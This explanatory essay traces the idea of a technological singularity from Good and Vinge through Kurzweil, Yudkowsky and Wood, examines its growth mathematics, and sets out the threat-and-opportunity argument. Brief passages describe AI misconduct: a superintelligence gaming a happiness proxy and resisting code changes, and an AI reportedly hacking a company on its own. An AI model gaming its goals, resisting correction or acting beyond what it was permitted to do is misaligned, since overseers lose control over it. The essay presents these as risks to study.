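# The technological singularity as a public cause: the case for it, the case against it, and the claim that AI is both a major threat and a major opportunity

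## What the singularity means and how a movement formed around it

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI smarter than humans changes the world so fast, or so deeply, that earlier methods of prediction fail. Versions of the idea circulated from the 1950s, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it its present name in the early 1980s. It became a public cause around 2000, when some people began to argue that such AI could arrive within decades, that it could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that the public should take up the issue. Others accept that such AI is possible but want its development slowed or banned. Still others think the singularity is a faith with no engineering programme behind it.

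Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. People set very different thresholds for AGI, so a forecast of it is of little use without the forecaster's definition.

### Three meanings of one word

Much of the disagreement about the singularity is between people who use the word to mean different things. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) mentions a count of nine overlapping theories. The word usually has one of three senses: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, or a point beyond which prediction fails.

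The oldest meaning of the singularity is accelerating change. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams generalised the rate at which coal output doubled into a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Half a century after Adams, the mathematician John von Neumann said something similar in conversation. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded his remark that technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark was not about machines that think.

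This sense of the word draws partly on economic history. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson infers that another such jump could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. But the early figures come from population growth, and two jumps are very few to extrapolate from.

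The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the mechanism to a 1959 text by Good. He named it six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He guessed that it would consist largely of vast artificial neural circuitry. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes his central argument in full. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first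 such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Nobody did, but the argument depends on how much better each new machine is, not on the date, and the passage doesn't specify this. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a gain of 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the last. The improvements would never stop, but no machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Good writes that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the passage gives no reason to rule out this outcome.

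Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, and he put the idea into print in *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world "will pass far beyond our understanding", and he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. The problem was partly professional, since a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

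Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge explained the idea at greater length. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", because something other than people will be doing the inventing. He listed four ways it could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's by treating smarter-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

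Vinge said he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", in a remark preserved by Elon University. Yet his 1993 essay discusses what may lie beyond it, including human extinction and a world in which lesser machine minds fill odd niches as components of greater ones. Since he made such predictions himself, he could better defend the weaker claim that events beyond the singularity are much harder to predict than usual.

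One of these could happen without another. Technology might keep accelerating for a century with people still in charge. An intelligence explosion might be predictable in outline, just as a weak chess player can't foresee a strong opponent's moves but can foresee losing. And the future might become unpredictable once a single mind was somewhat smarter than any human, even if no runaway improvement followed. Yudkowsky, who did most to turn the idea into a movement, went further in 2007 and argued that the definitions contradict one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, extends his trend lines past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while on Vinge's account trend lines are useless beyond that point. Others in the movement didn't always separate the senses. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at Yudkowsky's institute, treated "intelligence explosion" and "technological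 singularity" as two names for one event.

### Why exponential growth has no singular point

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity is no longer well-behaved, often because it becomes infinite. Hutter, a computer scientist, builds on this by defining a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. By his definition, exponential growth never produces a singularity, although popular writing tends to treat "exponential" and "singular" as near synonyms.

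If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate kx, in proportion to its current size, then x = e^(kt). When k is 0.1, x is about 2.7 at time 10 and about 22,000 at time 100. It becomes enormous but is finite at every finite time, and it always takes about 6.9 units of time to double.

If x starts at 1 and grows at the rate kx², with k = 0.1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − kt), and the denominator reaches zero at time 10. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

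| Time | Growth at rate kx | Growth at rate kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

For the first half of the run, someone with noisy data could easily mistake one curve for the other. They differ in doubling time. On the hyperbolic curve, the first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit before time 10.

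Growth at the rate kx^p becomes infinite in finite time for any power p above 1, not only the square, and never does for a power of 1 or less. With p at 1.1 and the same k, it becomes infinite at time 100. So the mathematical question behind the singularity is just whether the rate of improvement rises more than in proportion to ability.

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which Hutter quotes, starts from assumptions that guarantee a singularity. Computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are AIs running on the computers. After the first two years their speed doubles, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years. Hutter finds this the most compelling argument for a singularity and credits the underlying law to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in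 1985. The argument assumes that only thinking time limits chip development. If a factory takes three years to build, it still takes three years when its designers think a thousand times faster, so the time between doublings stops shrinking.

Some models fit a hyperbolic curve to world population up to the early 1970s. In these models, more people meant more inventors and more inventions, which let the land feed more people. Population then stopped following the curve. Hutter expects something similar in computing, because the laws of nature will probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense. He adds that present computers are so far below the physical limits that a planet turned into the best possible computer would be a reasonable approximation to a singularity. The infinity is best read as a sign that the equation stops holding at some point before the date at which it reaches infinity.

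Good doesn't specify a growth law. The feedback he describes could produce hyperbolic or exponential growth, or it could die out, as in the example of shrinking gains. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but he describes hyperbolic growth, since each generation of minds creates the next "on a still-shorter time scale". (Shrinking intervals alone don't guarantee infinite growth in a finite time, because intervals of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on add up to an infinite time.) His horizon doesn't require infinite growth, because a large but finite jump in intelligence would also defeat his models.

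Kurzweil assumes that technological growth is exponential. According to Fisher and Severini, his "Law of Accelerating Returns" holds that each technology levels off in turn, but the succession of technologies produces constant exponential growth overall. An exponential curve has no singular point, so his date of about 2045 marks when growth reaches a chosen level, roughly when machine intelligence far exceeds that of all human brains combined. A different level would give a different date. Hutter remarks that Kurzweil is also a master of double exponential and singular plots, and warns readers to look at how he selects the data.

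### From a word to a movement

For about a decade after the *Omni* column, the singularity was mainly a subject for science-fiction writers and their readers. By spring 1994 it was familiar enough to make fun of. A passage from the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, describes an "illness" whose sufferers talk excitedly about the Singularity and consider genetic engineering obsolete.

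Mark Plus, one of a group of technological optimists called the Extropians, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes the concept of a Singularity, but he did little with the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a movement, asked Plus for ownership of it, got it, and redefined it to involve activism. In his usage, a Singularitarian works to bring the singularity about, along the lines set out in his *Singularitarian Principles*. Kurzweil later broadened the term to include anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Yudkowsky's stricter usage is more helpful for following a public cause, because many people expect a singularity but do nothing to bring it about.

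In 2000 Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first wanted to speed up the singularity, but within about eight months he had started to doubt that high intelligence would bring goodwill, and he turned to how to build an AI that would be friendly to people. From then on, the Institute studied Good's intelligence explosion and how to survive it.

The Institute's best publicity came from the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran from 2006 to 2012. Hutter reports attendance approaching a thousand. One press release, Singularity University (2012), gives two accounts of who started the Summit, naming the Institute in the opening paragraph and Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel near the end. *The Singularity Wars*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a long-time follower of the Institute, describes the Summit as off-topic for its own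 organisers, since speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them and someone from the Institute only occasionally talked about the intelligence explosion. In a comment on the essay, a reader who knew the board minutes added that Kurzweil was unaware he was on the Institute's board for most of his time there.

Kurzweil announced his own venture, Singularity University, at the TED conference in February 2009. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private space flight, had the idea while reading Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. About 40 students would spend nine weeks at NASA's Ames campus in Silicon Valley, at $25,000 each, studying how fast-growing technologies might help with problems such as poor health and poverty. Such work does not require a machine smarter than a person, and Yudkowsky called it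 "technoyay", according to *The Singularity Wars*.

Singularity University and the Singularity Institute were a short drive apart and both had "Singularity" in their names, but they had little else in common. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org domain. The Institute would continue under a new name, spend the money on technical research, and look for mathematicians to hire. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000.

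In January 2013 the organization became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI said it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale "to avoid brand confusion" with the University. It said it chose this particular name based on market research. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had advised a general name that would still fit if the organization changed direction. Its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

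Commentators have read more into the name change. According to *The Singularity Wars*, "artificial intelligence" had been an embarrassing phrase in the software industry since the funding collapse of the early 1990s, "singularity" had come to mean gadget enthusiasm, and the Institute "managed to ditch two taboo words at once". This is the opinion of one follower, who was pleased with the change. The researchers' dislike of partisan-sounding names lends it some support, but their remarks bear on the choice of a new name, which the Institute needed because it had sold the old one.

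Fisher and Severini think, more broadly, that the movement went out of fashion in the years that followed. They think some people who still expected AI to transform society stopped using the movement's language because Kurzweil's version, with its talk of destiny, sounded mystical. They doubt that these people also gave up its assumptions. This may well describe how opinion changed, but the terms of the sale can be explained without such a change.

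### The word comes back

People running AI companies revived the term. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "near the singularity; unclear which side." That June, he wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity had already passed the "event horizon" on the way to digital superintelligence. But Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman described only a "larval version" of AI improving itself, which he distinguished from a system "completely autonomously updating its own code".

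By the summer of 2026 Altman had dropped this caution. In July he told the podcast *Relentless* that humanity was "now, like, in the singularity", and Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) reports that he expects the result to be "hugely positive" for the world. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that he spoke days after his company's AI had hacked another company on its own. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, had posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, a few days before Altman's remark. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been more careful in May, when he placed humanity "in the foothills". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture titled "Inside the Event Horizon" to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Clark (2026) wrote in his newsletter, *Import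 AI 477*, that it was evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity".

According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained on Substack that none of the chief executives making these claims had defined the term. The older meanings help clarify what they might be claiming. Altman also described the transition as "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. That is accelerating change, and an exponential curve has no singular point for anyone to be in. His "event horizon" is closer to Vinge's meaning, but nobody could check a claim to have crossed it by looking around. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Business Insider, in remarks that The Week quoted, that someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon without noticing anything, and everything looks as it did before.

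Good's meaning is the one we can test against evidence, because AI systems either are or aren't designing their own successors without people directing the work. Shivam makes the same point about recursive self-improvement, the current name for the process. In the summer of 2026, Bostrom thought AI showed the "first stirrings" of it. He added that existing systems still could not learn continually, so using one was like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

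## The case for pursuing the singularity as a public cause

Yudkowsky, Kurzweil, and David Wood, who has chaired discussions at the group London Futurists since 2008, have all argued that people should do more than wait for the singularity. All three think that machines can surpass human intelligence and that this could do enormous good. They disagree on most of the questions a campaign would have to settle, including whether to hurry.

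### What Yudkowsky asked of a Singularitarian

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out nine principles, which he revised in April 2001. Four define a Singularitarian. The other five describe opinions he thought most Singularitarians shared, and he accepted that any of those could prove wrong without affecting the definition.

The principle Yudkowsky called Singularity concerns what a person thinks will happen, and it accepts a wide range of expectations. Someone who expects only very fast economic growth and an end to hunger qualifies, and so does someone who expects every human to live on as software in a private paradise. Yudkowsky thought both should divide their efforts in about the same way. This is less obvious than he suggests, because someone who expects only fast growth has much less reason to worry about the goals a superhuman machine might pursue.

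The principle of activism requires a Singularitarian to work for the Singularity. On Yudkowsky's rough scale, helping when a chance comes along rates 25%, looking for chances rates 50%, and planning and creating them rates 80%. He conceded that for many people activism might mean waiting for something to do, at least until the Singularity Institute got going.

Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the singularity is a natural event that people bring about with machines, not by supernatural means such as chanting a spell. Adopting a wise new philosophy doesn't count either, because Yudkowsky held that greater-than-human intelligence has to involve better hardware. A Singularitarian could have religious reasons for joining in as long as those reasons didn't affect the engineering, though critics have still read the whole movement as a religion.

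Globalism means being willing to share the fate of everyone else. Yudkowsky compared the word "Singularitarian" to "libertarian", which doesn't fit someone who wants liberty only for himself. Likewise, someone who hopes to be the first person uploaded to a computer and to leave the rest of humanity behind wants a singularity but is not a Singularitarian. A Singularitarian may even believe that the singularity will exterminate humanity, provided she expects to die with the others. The principle rules out seeking private advantage, but it doesn't require Singularitarians to consult the other six billion people first.

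### The race against superweapons

Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible. He believed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, would inevitably lead to a very short world war. Sooner or later, he said, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and "we can only choose which will come first". He preferred the superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience.

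He saw no point in delay, because humanity would face the same choice later and people would die of old age in the meantime, including his four living grandparents. Enforcing a delay would also take coercion, which he expected to push the key technologies into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists.

The part of this argument about timing is sound. Suppose a superweapon and a superintelligence are equally likely to arrive in any given year. The superintelligence then has a 50% chance of coming first, and doubling the pace of AI work raises that to 67%. But survival also depends on the superintelligence turning out well. If the chance of that is 60% with careful work and 40% with hurried work, hurrying lowers the overall chance of a good result from 30% to 27%. These numbers are invented, and others would favour speed. The argument needs some reason to think that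 haste does little harm to how the superintelligence turns out.

Yudkowsky once believed that intelligent machines would be benevolent, which gave him a reason to pursue the singularity. In the 2001 text he still thinks a superintelligence would probably be ethical, but he no longer knows whether its ethics would look like kindness to people. He says it might have no reason to be fond of humanity and might break us up for spare atoms. The text still includes the advice to build it as fast as possible, though he later reversed that advice and called for a ban.

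He puts deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. If a successful singularity would end death, each year of delay would mean that many more deaths. The world then had about six billion people, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 60 million lives, counting only people already alive. On his own figures, a year's delay would therefore save roughly as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk by one point. Whether it would cut the risk that much depends on how people used the year.

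Yudkowsky also argued from the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. If a species could carry on indefinitely with ordinary minds, he reasoned, an earlier one would already have filled the universe, including Earth. Something must therefore happen to all of them, even those that tried hard to avoid it. He admitted that he could think of no outcome, good or bad, that would explain why we see no sign of them. A year later, Kurzweil concluded from the same evidence that there are probably no other civilisations and that ours is in the lead. If Kurzweil is right, there were no earlier species, and the lack of alien civilisations doesn't support Yudkowsky's argument.

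Even if the singularity were certain to exterminate humanity, Yudkowsky did not think this would rule out pursuing it. He thought humanity might share the goal of dying in the creation of something better, which he considered less pointless than dying of old age. This argument is a poor way to win public support.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's (2001) case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* does not depend on a race. It begins with feedback, in which people use the best tools of one period to make the tools of the next, so progress speeds up. Each method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off near its limits, and a new method takes over in time to keep overall growth exponential.

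Kurzweil's main evidence is the price of computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy for 49 machines from across the twentieth century, which used five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Computing power per dollar also grew faster over time, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

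He supports the plot with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Next he adds that total spending on computing also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to spending times V. Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and he calls the result double exponential growth. (The final formula he prints gives something slower, with an exponent that rises as the square of time. His equations do lead to a double exponential, though, and so does the curve he fits to the 49 machines.)

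To get dates from his curve, he estimates that a human brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. On the curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains in about 2049.

Kurzweil is better known for two other dates, 2029 and 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and his prediction that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The 2029 date doesn't follow from the law alone, because the law forecasts hardware, and Kurzweil himself says that sufficient hardware is necessary but not enough for human-level intelligence. He expected engineers to create the software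 by copying the design of the brain, with the help of microscopic robots that would scan it from inside by about 2030, but that is a separate forecast with no century-long plot to support it.

### From past curves to future ones

Kurzweil's hardware dates depend little on his estimate of the brain's complexity. He calculates a delay of only nine years if the brain is a thousand times more complex than he thinks, and a factor of a billion would delay the dates by about 24 years. The dates depend heavily on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. On his fitted curve, it is about 14 months in 2000 and has to fall to about eight by 2049. Starting from the curve's value in 2000 and varying only the doubling time gives very different dates.

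| Doubling time after 2000 | $1,000 buys one human brain | $1,000 buys all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps shrinking, as on Kurzweil's curve | about 2023 | about 2049 |
| Stays at about 14 months | about 2028 | about 2068 |
| Stays at two years | about 2046 | about 2112 |

A reader who accepts exponential growth but not the shrinking doubling time would therefore move the later date by about two decades.

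Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's later book, thinks the whole curve is the lower half of a single large S-curve. The data can't easily settle this. The growth rate of a standard S-curve falls in proportion to how close it is to its ceiling, so at 10% of the ceiling it is still 90% of the exponential rate, and scatter in the data hides the difference. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil thinks he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. They also show that S-curves are no safer than exponential curves for forecasting. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but use in the United States has since passed 90%.

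Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by saying that another method will take over. The Long Now Foundation (2005), summarising one of his talks, wrote without qualification that new paradigms "always arise to keep up the pace". His evidence is four changes of method within one industry. He also argues that there is money in finding the next method. When his company released a slightly better speech recogniser, sales rose, while the previous version would sell for only about a quarter of the price. Such demand makes people look for the next method, but it can't guarantee that one exists. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, although travellers would pay for speed.

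The computer scientist Jaron Lanier accused Kurzweil of choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answers that the trends get clearer as he adds more points, and asks whether Lanier really imagines that some calculator from 1901 offers better value than a machine from 2001. This is a good answer about computers, but it doesn't support his wider claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Nobody has a unit for progress in general comparable to calculations per dollar.

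Kurzweil's model also assumes that discoveries don't get harder to make. Fisher and Severini cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the same pace. A small change to Kurzweil's equations makes progress much slower. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of existing knowledge, it increases only as the square of time, so reaching a hundred times as much knowledge takes ten times as long. Machines that do research might supply the extra effort, but past trends don't support a forecast that relies on them, because it depends on Good's intelligence explosion.

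So the record is a fair reason to expect computing to keep getting cheaper for some years, possibly at an exponential rate, but a much weaker reason to expect every technology to accelerate for a century.

### Wood's appeal for wider support

Two decades after the other two, Wood made a different complaint in *The Singularity Principles*, a book that followed his *Vital Foresight* (2021) and is available online from Transpolitica. He says that the singularity may be the most important concept in human history, yet people greet it with sniggers and rolling eyes. He partly blames the subject's own "shadow", a set of distortions that includes the hype around AI products. He wants to dispel these distortions and attract serious attention while there is still time to influence the result.

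He uses "the singularity" to mean the arrival of AGI and the change in the human condition that comes with it. He defines AGI as AI that has as much common sense and general knowledge as any human and copes with surprises at least as well. In Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, he says that AGI could credibly arrive as early as 2030, though he finds arrival at some time before 2050 more credible. He doesn't rule any date in or out, because he sees no way to tell in advance whether fixing one weakness of current AI would also fix several others or prove harder than expected.

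Wood supports this openness partly with history. In 1902 the physicist Lord Kelvin told a reporter that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success, and within 17 years two airmen had flown the Atlantic non-stop. Columbus thought Japan was about 3,700 km west of the Canaries, when the accepted figure was nearer 20,000. His critics had the distance right, but neither he nor they knew there was a continent in the way. Wood suggests that AI researchers may likewise find an unexpected form of intelligence on the way to AGI. These are good stories about overconfident sceptics, but he picked them because the sceptics lost, and Columbus's critics would have been entirely right if the continent had not been there.

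Wood also lists fifteen ways in which AI might improve over five to ten years, from artificial training data to chips modelled on the brain. The fifteenth is to combine approaches. He counts 16 approaches, which make 120 pairs, and says that adding a third approach to each combination takes the number above five thousand, but 16 approaches make only 560 groups of three. Neither number is very informative, since he accepts that many of the combinations would add little. His evidence shows that AGI before 2050 is hard to rule out, but not that it is likely.

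Wood's argument about institutions is better, because it doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. He says that people have known about the threat of runaway climate change for decades but have only recently taken significant action. Rules for AGI would also have to overcome powerful interests, and he thinks they must be in place before anyone builds it, since people could no more outmanoeuvre a finished AGI than chimpanzees could displace humans. If safeguards take 25 years to agree and adopt, and AGI may arrive in 2050, the work had to start in 2025. Someone who considers 2050 only a possibility can accept this, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Wood adds that the same safeguards would be useful for biotechnology and other fast-moving fields, so the effort wouldn't be wasted if AGI came late.

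Wood hopes that more people will call themselves singularitarians, as he does on his business card. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* sums up the position in seven points, including that AI can in time surpass human general intelligence, that it won't automatically care about people, that it might do terrible harm without malice, that its arrival date is uncertain, and that a well-designed one could be wonderful for humanity. All seven are beliefs, so someone who wanted to ban superhuman AI could agree with every one. Yudkowsky's definition also requires a Singularitarian to want the machine built.

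This breadth makes the stance easier to accept but the label less informative. The label may also put people off. When Transpolitica launched an earlier political programme, it made the word "transhumanist" less prominent because the word provoked hostile reactions, and "singularitarian" is hardly less likely to provoke them.

### Speed, regulation and the public

Yudkowsky and Wood both insist that there is no time to lose, but Yudkowsky wanted to build the machine sooner, while Wood wants the safeguards in place sooner. One of Wood's 21 principles is to halt development if developers don't uphold the others. Kurzweil doesn't think anyone sets the pace. He says competition drives technology forward through millions of small advances, each of which pays for itself, and that we "would have to repeal capitalism" to stop it.

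On regulation, Yudkowsky held the most extreme position. He expected nanotechnology to cause a catastrophic war, and he still opposed banning or regulating it. He gave four reasons, under the heading of Nonsuppression:

- Every technology has both admirers and enemies. If each faction of futurists tries to suppress what the others are building, they will all lose to people with less foresight.
- A ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. He did favour stopping the spread of dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons once they exist, but thought it suicidal to suppress their development.
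- Fear spreads. A law on nanotechnology would lead to laws on AI and everything else, and he called this "future panic" the single greatest danger to everyone.
- Nobody understands the future well enough to choose which technologies to stop. He compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tires.

The last of these weakens the case for his own programme. If people can't trust themselves to decide which technologies to stop, they have no better reason to trust themselves to build a superintelligence as fast as possible on everyone's behalf.

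Kurzweil shared the worry about driving work underground but drew a narrower conclusion from it. The computer scientist Bill Joy had called in *Wired* magazine for giving up some dangerous lines of research. Kurzweil replied that the question is how finely to draw the line. He accepted giving up particular products, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild, but not a whole field such as nanotechnology, which he saw as the end result of a trend towards smaller parts across all of industry. He liked a proposal to make self-copying machines fetch their instructions from a secure central server, so that they couldn't multiply without permission. He also wanted regulatory oversight and expected a "constructive Luddite movement" to play a valuable part.

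He cited computer viruses as grounds for optimism, because defenders had largely contained them despite fears that they would destroy the networks they lived in. He anticipated the objection that viruses don't kill anyone, and replied that people would respond more seriously to a deadlier threat. But defenders learned to contain viruses by repairing the damage from thousands of attacks. A threat that could kill everyone might not allow that kind of practice, however seriously people took it.

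Wood goes further than either of them. He thinks a full solution needs economic incentives, legal frameworks and political oversight as well as clever technical design. The fear of driving work underground applies to his plan too, because a halt works only if it reaches every serious developer, including those in other countries. That objection is strong if a few people can do the banned work in a rented room, but weaker if the work needs a huge and visible plant.

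These positions imply very different roles for the public. In Yudkowsky's principles, the public is mostly a hazard. He says the singularity belongs to humanity, but he expected publicity to attract "loonies" and feared the consequences if anyone persuaded a member of Congress to regulate. His activists were a small band who would help one another build the singularity. Kurzweil's public consists mainly of customers, whose spending drives technology forward, plus some critics who scrutinize it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) lists the likelihood of government regulation among the criticisms he has to answer, alongside objections about software and the complexity of the brain.

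Only Wood needs many people to agree with him. His principles call for broad consensus, penalties for disinformation and enforceable law, which no small group can supply. His version is therefore the one that fits the ordinary sense of a public cause, though it is also the most vulnerable to ridicule.

### Why campaign for something inevitable?

Campaigning for the singularity looks pointless if it is bound to come, and if it isn't, its advocates have claimed too much. This objection applies most to Kurzweil, because he calls the emergence of computers that exceed the human brain inevitable. The Long Now Foundation noted that the dot-com boom and bust didn't show up on his graph of online sales. If a crash of that size didn't visibly change the trend, a few thousand activists are unlikely to change it.

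People can reasonably campaign over an event that is certain to happen, because it can still turn out in different ways. They campaign in elections, for example, even though everyone knows the vote will take place. Kurzweil calls technology a double-edged sword and says its twenty-first-century story has not been written yet. On this view, it makes sense to campaign for safeguards or for a fair share of the benefits, but not for speed, which he believes the market already ensures.

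Yudkowsky avoids the problem in another way. His principle of Ultratechnology holds that things happen because people make them happen, not because they are destined to. He thought that any species that lasts long enough will eventually produce a superintelligence, but not that it will do so before it produces a superweapon, and he hoped to change the order. Wood claims the least, since he leaves both the date and the result open, so the objection barely applies to him.

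Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong form of the belief, that AI will certainly transform society, from a weak form, that it probably will, and they argue that the strong form can help make itself true. Companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable have every reason to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. An advocate who convinces a government that AGI is coming regardless of what the government does therefore also gives it a reason to build AGI.

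## The argument that AI is both a major threat and a major opportunity

Yudkowsky's early case for haste depended on a superintelligence probably turning out to be ethical. As he lost confidence in that, he worked out a different reason for people to take up the subject, and it has since become the standard one. It has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the source of human power.
2. Much more of it could solve humanity's largest problems, or cause a larger one than any of them.
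3. Which of these happens depends on the goals of the machines that have it, and people must set those goals before the machines become too capable to correct.
4. Work on the goals is therefore very valuable now, even though nobody knows when the machines will arrive.

People who accept all four steps can still disagree about how fast anyone should build such machines.

### From intelligence to goals

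Yudkowsky set out the argument at length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. In his 2006 draft, he begins by arguing that the power of intelligence is clearest when humans are compared with other species. People who hear the word "intelligence" think instead of Einstein, and of the gap between clever and dull people. That makes intelligence look like a minor asset, since many brilliant professors are poor and a high IQ doesn't protect anyone from a gun. But human intelligence produced both guns and money, and chimpanzees can't run companies. Persuasion and strategy also happen in the brain, so Yudkowsky expects a machine with superhuman general intelligence to be good at those as well as at chess and mathematics.

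The comparison between species is good evidence that intelligence matters, but it doesn't show how quickly greater intelligence would bring greater power. By Yudkowsky's own account, human brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years. The difference between a village of that time and a country with a space programme comes from knowledge, tools and cooperation that took time to build up. A machine could copy the knowledge at once, but it would still have to run experiments and build equipment.

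Yudkowsky's next point is that an intelligent machine need not have human goals. "AI" covers every possible design for an artificial mind, and he says two of them might differ more than a person and a petunia do. To show that people find this hard to keep in mind, he cites an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects read stories about "Uncomp", a computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, but still tended to imagine it with a person's limits. Yudkowsky also warns against inferring what a powerful machine will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could cure every disease or bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but its abilities alone give no reason to expect either.

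Setting the goals is difficult because a system can pass tests for the wrong reason. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he says may be apocryphal, about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 100 photographs, half of them with tanks, and it classified another 100 perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

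He applies this to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn what happy people look and sound like and to value those signs of happiness. Such a machine might behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. A superintelligence could get far more by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. By then, Yudkowsky argues, nobody could change its code without its consent. Hibbard replied that the tank story doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a system keeps learning from the consequences of what it does, but this matters only if people can still control those consequences.

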